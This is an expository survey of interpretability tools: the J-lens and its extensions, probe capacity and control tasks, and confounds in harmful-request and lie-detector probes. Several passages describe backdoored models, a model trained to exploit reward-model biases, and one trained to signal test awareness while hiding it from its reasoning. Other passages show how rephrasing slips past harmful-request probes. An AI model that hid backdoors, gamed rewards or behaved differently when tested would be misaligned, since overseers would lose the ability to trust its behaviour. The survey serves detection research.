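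The theorem assumes that z is a function of h alone. In a transformer, z also depends on the activations at other positions, represented by c in the Mars example. With c present, the derivative and the regression slope can differ even if every variable is Gaussian. So the theorem helps show when the two kinds of lens should agree, but it doesn't establish that the J-lens is the best linear readout of a real model.

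Yan and colleagues identify two sources of error in the approximation: the later layers are nonlinear, and real activations aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3 8B, both errors are smaller in layers closer to the output. They offer this as an explanation for the poor readings in early layers. Their total error adds a squared error in the output vector to a squared error in the slope matrix, which have different units, so it is only a rough guide.

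### What a reading leaves out

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and the reader has to guess the rest. The list of tokens it produces also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model is computing how many legs a spider has, but the same words would appear if it were representing eight spiders.

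At some positions the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens, and they don't know whether it is noise from the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the three lenses almost never agree on the top word. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token, so the J-lens is most useful in the layers between.

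Even there, the J-lens describes only a small part of the activation. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations as weighted sums of up to about 25 J-lens directions, with no negative weights, the sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Much of the rest may be information that the model uses but is not about to put into words, such as the length of a line.

They propose two extensions for longer concepts. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including ones that take several tokens. For each word, Claude writes short passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. The researchers average the activations at the end of those passages and compute

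t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance of the activations. This is the LDA direction from the section on classifiers, with a constant added to the diagonal. Each word needs a few hundred forward passes.

On 126 multi-hop prompts, the J-lens got sharply worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about as good. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, like the tuned lens, as might be expected since both learn from correlations. A few words also rank high in many texts where they seem irrelevant.

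The second extension, the oracle lens, trains one language model to generate short phrases for an activation and another to turn phrases back into directions. In a fictional email scenario where the J-lens gave only "black", it produced "expose his affair and". After the activations were rescaled to equalise their spread in all directions, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. The oracle lens needs much more computation than the other lenses and was tested only on Claude Haiku 4.5.

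### Attempts to clean up the readings

Several groups have tried to reduce the noise while keeping a single matrix per layer. Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They squared the size of each pair's Jacobian and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the sum. Many of these strong pairs link a token to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve positions that affect, or are affected by, many other positions.

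They then refitted the lens on Qwen3 8B using only the strongest pairs. To score it, they counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20% and 16.5 with the top 1%. Multi-hop questions showed no improvement. The test used one model and 200 fitting examples, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

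In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) changed the backward pass instead. Their R-lens leaves the model's activations as they are but uses modified rules to carry the effect back through each layer. For example, it can treat the number that layer normalisation divides by as a constant. They report clearer readings in early layers, fewer irrelevant words and some concepts that the J-lens missed. If they are right, at least some of the noise in early layers comes from the lens, and those layers do contain concepts that words can describe. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens still uses the same vocabulary, so it doesn't solve the problem of concepts that need several tokens.

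The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and credit to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, uses the same kind of backward pass as the R-lens but averages more selectively. It sorts activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices. The weights come from tasks with known intermediate steps, and clusters that give incoherent readings get a small or negative weight. The J++-lens therefore needs labelled examples, so it loses one advantage of the original lens.

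Petrowitsch and colleagues used these lenses to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They trained backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B, found the main directions in which training had changed the weights, and decoded those directions into words. This is possible because a lens can decode any direction in the residual stream, not only activations. They then checked how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among the decoded words.

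Compared with the logit lens, the J-lens improved the typical rank within a layer in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the combined ranking across all layers, because the same unrelated words came up in many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined ranking in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11. But both lenses gave mixed results when they were used to decode differences in activations instead of weights.

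### What other groups have found

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked it around 11,000th in the first layer and still outside the top 400 eight layers later. Refitting the lens on 150 sequences changed little.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because ranking the correct answer is close to predicting the next word, a task on which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens. A fairer replication would look for intermediate concepts that don't appear in the output, though a model as small as GPT-2 may form few of them in a single pass. Still, the result suggests that researchers shouldn't trust the lens on small, old models without further checks. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how their findings depend on model size.

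The GPT-2 test also checked whether common words rank high simply because they are common. A constant term in the final step correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of word frequency, so it could push common words up either lens's list. Because both lenses share that term, it can't by itself explain why one did worse.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, applied the lens to Minerva 7B, a model trained on Italian and English. When a question assumed something false and asked about something else, the model accepted the false assumption for 18 of 25 facts. Davide and Collovà tested an intervention on 25 cases in which the model gave a false answer although the lens showed the true one at some layer. Removing the false word's direction from the residual stream during generation restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated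 word's direction or the true word's direction restored it in none.

They also trained a linear probe to detect truth, which reached 77% accuracy at layer 10. Removing its direction restored no answers, and they conclude that a property can be decodable without being usable to control the output. This is right in general, but the comparison is uneven. The probe's direction represented truth in the abstract, while the lens's direction came from layers 19 to 29 and represented the exact word the model was about to say. Davide and Collovà also say the effective directions came from the J-lens "or plain unembedding", so the Jacobian may not have been necessary.

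The lens is probably most useful at present for suggesting what to investigate. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of its reward model (a second model that grades outputs during training), the lens returned "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick". These words would give an investigator who knew nothing about either model a good place to start. But a suggestive word alone is weak evidence of a behaviour, because the investigator also needs to know how often the word appears in models without that behaviour.

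Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts and triggers but with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like backdoor detections until they checked these controls.

### A probe, a lens and a question-answering model on one task

Testing the lens as a detector requires cases where the right answer is known. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created such cases for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. This matters in safety testing because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better as a result, without mentioning it. They trained a version of Qwen3.5 27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any discussion of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it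 appeared.

They compared three methods, all built on the original model, before it had learned what the symbol meant:

- Ten linear probes, trained on prompts or reasoning traces to do with being tested.
- The J-lens, with 22 ways of turning its word probabilities into a score. Most used lists of words associated with testing and with ordinary use, and averaged over layers 24 to 58.
- An Activation Oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the model that receives an activation and answers questions about it. Here the question was whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment.

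All three worked best at the position just before the model began its reasoning, and the table gives AUROC at that position. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets contain prompts meant to study awareness of testing.

| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
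| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median with one word list and the lowest with the other, even though the activations and the lens are the same. The extended version also subtracts the score of words about ordinary use from the score of words about testing. The lens can be fitted without labels, but using it as a detector requires choosing words, and that choice changed the median more than switching from the extended lens to the probe or the oracle did.

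These medians are probably too favourable. On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.519 and 0.657 for the two lens scores, and 0.562 for the oracle. The columns for the probe, the extended lens and the oracle also show only the best of many versions, chosen by their results on these same prompts. The best of 22 versions tends to look good partly by luck. On Triggers, no method did reliably better than guessing.

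The symbol is also an imperfect label because it followed signs of an exam-style question much more closely than suspicions about a user's intentions, so a method would get little credit for detecting those suspicions. Further training had changed the model since the methods were built, which may have worsened all of their results. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is yet reliable for this task, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

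## How much of the score comes from the probe itself

A probe can compute a property that the network never computed. Suppose a transformer reads a string of brackets, and its activations record only how many opening and closing brackets have come so far. A probe that subtracts one count from the other will get the nesting depth right every time, although the network did no subtraction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) notes that depth is a linear function of the counts, so even a linear probe can do this. In Jiang's small transformers, a linear probe read the depth with 99.2% accuracy after the first of four layers. That figure alone doesn't show whether the network had computed the depth or only kept the counts.

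A probe's capacity is the range of functions it can learn. A probe with higher capacity can find information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but it can also compute more of the answer itself.

### Fitting any labels at all

The section on training classifiers mentioned that a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can separate up to 4,097 points under any labels. To see why, take 2,000 activations and give each one a label y of 1 or −1, by coin flip if we like. The probe fits them all perfectly if it satisfies

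w·x_i + b = y_i for every i from 1 to 2,000.

These are 2,000 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 weights and the constant). If the points are in general position, meaning that none of the equations are redundant or contradictory, a solution exists for each of the 2^2000 possible labellings, so the probe can always reach perfect training accuracy.

Adding data only slowly reduces a linear probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. Half of all two-class labellings of 8,194 points in general position are still linearly separable in this space, by a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

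Probes are often fitted to small datasets. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) fitted linear probes with 2,048 coordinates to a benchmark of 191 questions. They reported accuracy on held-out questions, which was necessary because an unregularised probe could have matched any set of answers to the questions it was fitted on.

Testing on new data exposes this kind of memorisation only if the new data doesn't repeat what was in the training data. Words recur in language, so a part-of-speech probe could score well on test data just by giving each word the tag it usually had in training.

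### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could do by memorising words. They replaced each word's real label with an arbitrary one that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "hour" is assigned the tag "verb", every "hour" in the training and test data is labelled a verb, whatever the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control in the same way. It assigns each unique word a random tag and relabels the training, validation and test sets accordingly.

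Since the tags are random, the network can't have learned them. A probe can only solve the control task by identifying each word from its activation and memorising the word's tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the others. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions with LSTMs, an older type of network. They used about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags, and drew the random tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

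| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, using only 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but their accuracy on the control differs by almost 29 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control, so the small gain on the real task could easily come from better memorisation. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, slightly lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probe.

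Low selectivity means that the real score can't rule out memorisation. Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score came from the network and how much from the probe, so we can't conclude that only 4.5 of the 97.3 points came from ELMo. The control shows how well the probe could have done by memorising, but a probe trained on real tags may not have relied on memorisation.

On a harder task, a simple probe can be less accurate than a larger one. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control task, the answer for each word type was always the word itself, always the first word in the sentence or always the last. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity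 was negative. Hewitt and Liang accept that the larger probe may still be worth using here, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

When a property belongs to the word itself, as with the sound of "hour", keeping test words out of the training data, as described earlier, prevents this kind of memorisation. Part of speech is harder to test this way because researchers usually want to know how the network handles familiar words whose role depends on context, such as "love" as a noun or a verb.

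### What shuffled labels measure

A control task measures a probe's capacity only if inputs recur in the test data with the same random labels. A probe that has memorised "hour" as a verb will then be right when "hour" appears again. If each input appears only once, memorised labels don't help on the test data, so a linear probe, an enormous neural network and a complete lookup table would all do no better than guessing, even though their capacities are very different.

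Two recent papers use controls of this second kind. Zhang and colleagues studied a model that answers questions about images and passes extra vectors, called latents, back to itself before answering. They trained probes to predict the correct letter, A to D, from the activation that produces the answer and from a latent. Their control gave each of the 191 questions a random letter, then repeated the same five-fold cross-validation. Each probe is tested only on questions it was not trained on, so memorising the random letters does not help. Even a high-capacity probe would therefore be expected to score no better than chance on this control, although Zhang and colleagues interpret above-chance accuracy as a sign of probe capacity.

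The paper's control also exaggerates the selectivity. It picks each of the four letters with equal probability, while the correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions. Always answering A would score 37.2% on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, so a probe could get a selectivity of about 12 points just by learning which letter is most common. The accuracies at the answer position, 48.7% to 69.1%, are well above 37.2%. Those at the latent are 32.5% to 41.9%, which fits the paper's conclusion that the latent contains little information about the answer.

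Jiang's control swaps whole label sequences between input sequences, and the test sequences are separate from the training ones. Short beginnings recur across sequences, but each copy now has labels from another sequence, so the probe has no consistent label to memorise. On bracket depth, the control probes scored 24.2% to 24.3%, the same as guessing from position alone. A far larger probe would have scored about the same, so the control doesn't measure probe capacity. It is still useful as a position baseline, because swapping whole sequences preserves the link between a position and its typical depth.

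By contrast, the "origin control" in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) meets the condition. The paper's probes predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe might do well by recognising the position alone. The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Positions recur in the test data, so the control accuracy shows how well a probe can do with this shortcut.

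Shuffled labels without recurrence are useful for finding leaks. If a probe scores well on them, information about the test labels probably leaked into training, for instance because duplicates of an input share a label or because someone used all the labels to select which coordinates to keep.

Part of a probe's score can also come from searching for the best layer. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined difference-of-means probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a probe takes its direction from one set of prompts and is scored on others, so Noël argues that capacity isn't the main worry. But the published score is the AUROC's greatest distance from 0.5 at any layer, and with dozens of layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will do fairly well at one of them.

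Noël rebuilt the directions from the same pairs of prompts, but chose at random which prompt in each pair counted as the test. These scrambled directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format. The scrambled directions' scores probably come in part from superficial differences between the two classes of scoring prompts, which the next section covers.

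### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower. It follows that

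I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate, however large it is. Restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this definition, Pimentel and colleagues argue, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and activations that encode the property.

The next step of their argument is more damaging to probing in general. They assume that a network never produces exactly the same activation for two different inputs, which is plausible when the activations are vectors of real numbers. It is then possible in principle to recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information about T as the sentence does. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result for every layer of every such network,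 and the result would describe only the language.

The argument is valid, but it assumes a probe with unlimited capacity and unlimited data, and the paper's experiments show how much this matters. The probes were deep neural networks trained on a multilingual version of the language model BERT, with the best of 50 chosen for each estimate. For comparison, the same kind of probe was trained on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's use of context removed only another 0.16 bits.

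In six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no better than the one for fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT can't leave more uncertainty than fastText, because its activation identifies the word and so contains everything that fastText's fixed vector does. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little data to learn how to extract all of this information. Even these large probes were therefore partly measuring how easy the information was to extract.

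They accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to measure, but call for a more rigorous definition of it, which they don't think control tasks provide. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so choosing probes by their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising well, given that learning words is itself partly memorisation. This is a fair point about language, but if a probe memorises tags from its own training data, its success is no evidence that the network had learned them.

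*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its probe is a learned prompt that gets the frozen language model to produce the label. This probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually make it easy to identify the word, and any method that can use this will do better on the control task. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two layers may mean only that words are easier to identify from one of them.

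### Measuring ease in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a precise way to measure ease of extraction. In its setup, two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe saves bits because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits to send. But the receiver also needs the probe, and the more information it takes to specify the probe, the smaller the saving.

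Online coding includes this cost without sending the probe itself. The sender divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. The first block goes out with no probe at all, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the second. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. The total length is

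L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_j | x_j)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A property that the probe learns from a few examples gives a short code, and one that it must memorise item by item gives a long one.

For example, suppose we send 1,000 yes-or-no labels using activations from two different layers. These invented figures give the average cost per label, in bits:

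| Labels | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 330 | 450 |

By the final block, probes on the two layers score equally well, but the code for layer B is 120 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that score.

Voita and Titov measured code length on the tasks from Hewitt and Liang. Using ELMo's layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every context, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% on part of speech and 96.3% on the control task's random tags. The higher accuracy on random tags makes sense because each word has only one, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on context that layer 0 doesn't include. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random ones. The probe eventually memorised the random tags, and the code length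 reflects how many examples that took.

A different approach is to fix the family of probes in advance and measure only the information which that family can use. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2020, and Pimentel and colleagues mention it as a possible exception when they say that nobody had yet made ease of extraction precise. If V is the family, such as all linear probes, the usable information is

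I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in V can achieve, and H_V(T) is the same for probes that don't see the activation.

Unlike mutual information, I_V can increase from one layer to the next when a layer puts a property into a form that functions in V can extract. If V includes every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information and the objection applies in full again.

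The formula is nearly the same as the estimate Pimentel and colleagues use, but the interpretation differs. They treat the gap between a real probe and a perfect one as an error, whereas the definition of usable information includes the probe's limits. Under that definition, the Turkish result is no longer paradoxical, because a probe of that kind, trained on about 38,000 words, could use more of what was in the fastText vectors.

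Neither measure determines which family of probes to use. A code length also depends on how the probe learns and how the sender divides the data into blocks. The argument for using linear probes on a transformer is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream (see the first section). A researcher who chooses a larger family should report the result as information available to that family.

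### Subtracting what comes for free

A useful baseline is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture, which removes only what training added. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes for part of speech did almost as well on LSTMs with random weights as on trained ones. The gap became clear only when they gave the probes less training data. Random layers usually don't destroy much information, so a probe with plenty of examples can still identify the word and sometimes its neighbours.

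Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison, passing ELMo's fixed word vectors through an untrained LSTM. These are the results for linear and bilinear probes, in percent:

| Activations | Part of speech | Selectivity | Grammatical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

The baseline combined the trained model's word vectors with a random LSTM. Compared with this baseline, training the LSTM added at most 0.9 points on part of speech, so little of the 97.2% score came from that training. On grammatical dependence, it added 9.8 points in the first layer. Subtracting the baseline score removes the contribution of the word vectors as well as that of the random LSTM, so a baseline with random weights throughout would subtract less.

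Training may have added useful features even when probes score only slightly higher on a trained network than on an untrained one. On part of speech, probes on ELMo's second layer beat those on the untrained network by only 0.3 points, but their control accuracy is 65.2%, compared with 75.7% for the untrained network. Because probes can't identify words as easily from the second layer but label parts of speech just as well, Hewitt and Liang conclude that these probes must rely more on features that ELMo learned.

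Another baseline applies the probe, or a simpler rule, to the raw input. The difference between its score and the main probe's score measures what the activations provide beyond the surface of the text. For example, a simple rule could predict whether a word starts with a vowel sound by checking whether its first letter is a vowel. This works for most English words, so a probe has to beat it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The fastText comparison in Pimentel and colleagues' study likewise removes what the word alone reveals about its part of speech.

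Jiang used several raw-input baselines in an experiment on strings with two types of bracket. The task was to predict the type of the innermost bracket still open. Jiang tested this only where the latest token was a closing bracket and the innermost open bracket was from at least eight tokens earlier. Guessing from the current token or from the position gave about 50% accuracy, which is chance. Counts of the tokens so far gave 75.5%, even though they don't record the order of the brackets. Jiang therefore built a second test set, matched so that the counts and the last four tokens together gave exactly 50%.

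He then compared two groups of transformers trained on the same strings. One group had learned to predict the type of the open bracket and the other only the nesting depth. After the third of four layers, linear probes identified the type with 96.1% accuracy in the first group and 54.3% in the second. The inputs and the probe design were the same, so probe capacity can't explain the difference. Probes with a hidden layer didn't recover the type in the second group either. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than a comparison with an untrained network, because both groups are working models. It is rarely possible with large language models because it requires training a second one.

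### Black or white, mine or yours

A probe can succeed too easily, but a linear probe can also fail even when the network represents the property linearly, as happened with a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. It learned to predict legal next moves, though its input never included the board. To test whether its activations encoded the board, they trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least about 20% of squares at every layer of the network, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified less than 2% at the best layer. On an untrained copy of the network, probes with a hidden layer had an error of about 26%, so their low error on the trained network depended on what it had learned. The natural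 conclusion was that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then reached over 99% accuracy in the later layers. These labels suit the network's task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players when each disc is described as one's own or the opponent's.

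A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let c be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s and c are equal, so

colour = s × c

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the activation has one direction for s and another for c. A linear probe can only compute αs + βc + b, and no choice of α, β and b gives the right colour in all four cases. If it is right for three of them, it must be wrong for the fourth. A hidden layer with two units is enough to solve the problem:

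ReLU(s + c) + ReLU(−s − c)

This equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. So the probe with a hidden layer may have worked out "black" itself, by combining "mine" with whose turn it was. The board information came from the network, but the network may never have computed "black".

A linear probe can therefore fail because of the label the researcher chose. When adding a hidden layer to the probe greatly improves the score, the network may store the property in a nonlinear form, or it may store simpler linear features from which the probe computes the property. In Othello, fitting separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns would have helped to distinguish these cases, since c is constant within each group and colour then depends only on s. Trying other labels also takes little work, but the label that works needs a final test on fresh data.

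## Spurious correlations and unfamiliar inputs

Limiting a probe's capacity doesn't stop it from learning the wrong property. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise harmful requests, and 90% of the harmful training texts happen to be commands ("Write a virus that ..."), compared with 10% of the harmless ones. Grammatical mood is then a confound, a feature that goes along with the label and that the probe may read in the label's place. A probe that calls every command harmful and everything else harmless needs only one direction in activation space. Its accuracy depends on the test data:

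| Test data | Harmful texts that are commands | Harmless texts that are commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Link reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A random split of the original data puts the same confound in the test set, so the researcher sees only the 90%. A control task wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a probe this simple can't memorise random labels.

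Training does not favor harmfulness itself over mood, even if the activations represent harmfulness. Suppose a second direction indicates harm directly but is right for only 80% of texts, and its errors are independent of those in the mood cue. The two cues disagree on 26% of the training texts, and mood is right in 69% of those cases. The most accurate probe for this data therefore follows mood whenever the cues disagree, and more data from the same source would not change that.

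Applying the probe to the reversed data is an example of distribution shift, meaning any difference between a probe's training inputs and the inputs it later receives. Some shifts break the link between a confound and the label. Others, such as a change from short prompts to very long ones, can cause errors even when the training data contains no confound.

### Harmful requests and how people phrase them

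Several groups have proposed probes as low-compute filters for harmful requests and reported nearly perfect accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, retested the idea on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They usually took the last token's activation at the last layer and trained a support vector machine on it, another way to fit a boundary between two classes. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chat models, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

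The probes were always more than 98% accurate on held-out texts from the collections they were trained on, but they did far worse on other collections. At the middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell from 99.7% on familiar data to 38.4% on AdvBench. AdvBench accuracy was also low at the first layer (24.0%) and the last (34.2%). A probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B classified only 0.4% of AdvBench correctly.

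AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures are the share of harmful requests that the probe caught. A probe can miss most of them because its scores have shifted below the cut-off, even if harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones. The false alarms on Dolly, a new collection of harmless texts, help to distinguish such a shift from a failure to separate the classes. The last-layer probe on Gemma 3 4B flagged 34.2% of AdvBench and 15.4% of Dolly, so it could still separate the classes a little. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.4% of AdvBench and 5.4% of Dolly, so it was more likely to flag harmless texts than harmful ones.

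That result resembles the reversed case in the example. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that classified questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well on the training collections and miss nearly every prompt in AdvBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words, on the same collections. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. A high score on these collections therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

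They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these cleaned requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the instruction pattern, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The content was harmless in both versions, so the difference must come largely from the phrasing.

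The cleaning may have introduced its own confound. The prompt asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned texts were probably strange. Rewording could have removed this strangeness along with the instruction pattern. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would also have shown whether the probes still caught them.

Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

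Other classifiers had the same problem. Logistic regression and a network with 100 hidden neurons also reached 99.0% accuracy on familiar data, but labelled only about 23–30% of the cleaned requests correctly. When asked directly whether a text was harmful, the language models themselves were right 96.5–100% of the time, including on AdvBench. But this test used only the original texts, so we don't know how accurate the models would have been on the cleaned ones.

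The study is strong evidence that a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless collection can be useless as a filter. It is much weaker evidence that activations lack a good direction for harmfulness, because the probe could fit its training data without finding one.

### What lie detectors detect

A chat model's true answers are usually the ones to which it assigns the highest probability, and they usually comply with its instructions. A lie detector may learn to detect either of these properties instead of truth.

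von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested nine probes based on earlier work, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. All were linear, and they differed mostly in their training data. The test used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 questions, the ordinary assistant gave a true answer and the model playing a persona gave a false one.

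They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the persona sincerely believes it. They reasoned that a user receives the same misinformation either way. The more common definition requires a liar to disbelieve the statement, and under that definition a probe that followed the persona's beliefs might not be making a mistake.

In the simplest test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it. A probe could get a perfect score just by detecting whether the prompt described a persona. Therefore, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that only the answers differed.

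In additional tests, one suspected confound always favoured the false answer. For likelihood, a made-up quiz awarded points for wrong answers. After sixteen rounds, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every pair. For the persona's belief, the prompt described a character, such as Nora, who privately thought 7 × 6 was 13 but was free to give either answer. For compliance, the prompt might require square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 was then written "(13)" and the false one "[11]", so only the false answer followed the rule. Other items required round brackets, so the type of bracket didn't reveal which answer was true.

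The table shows AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

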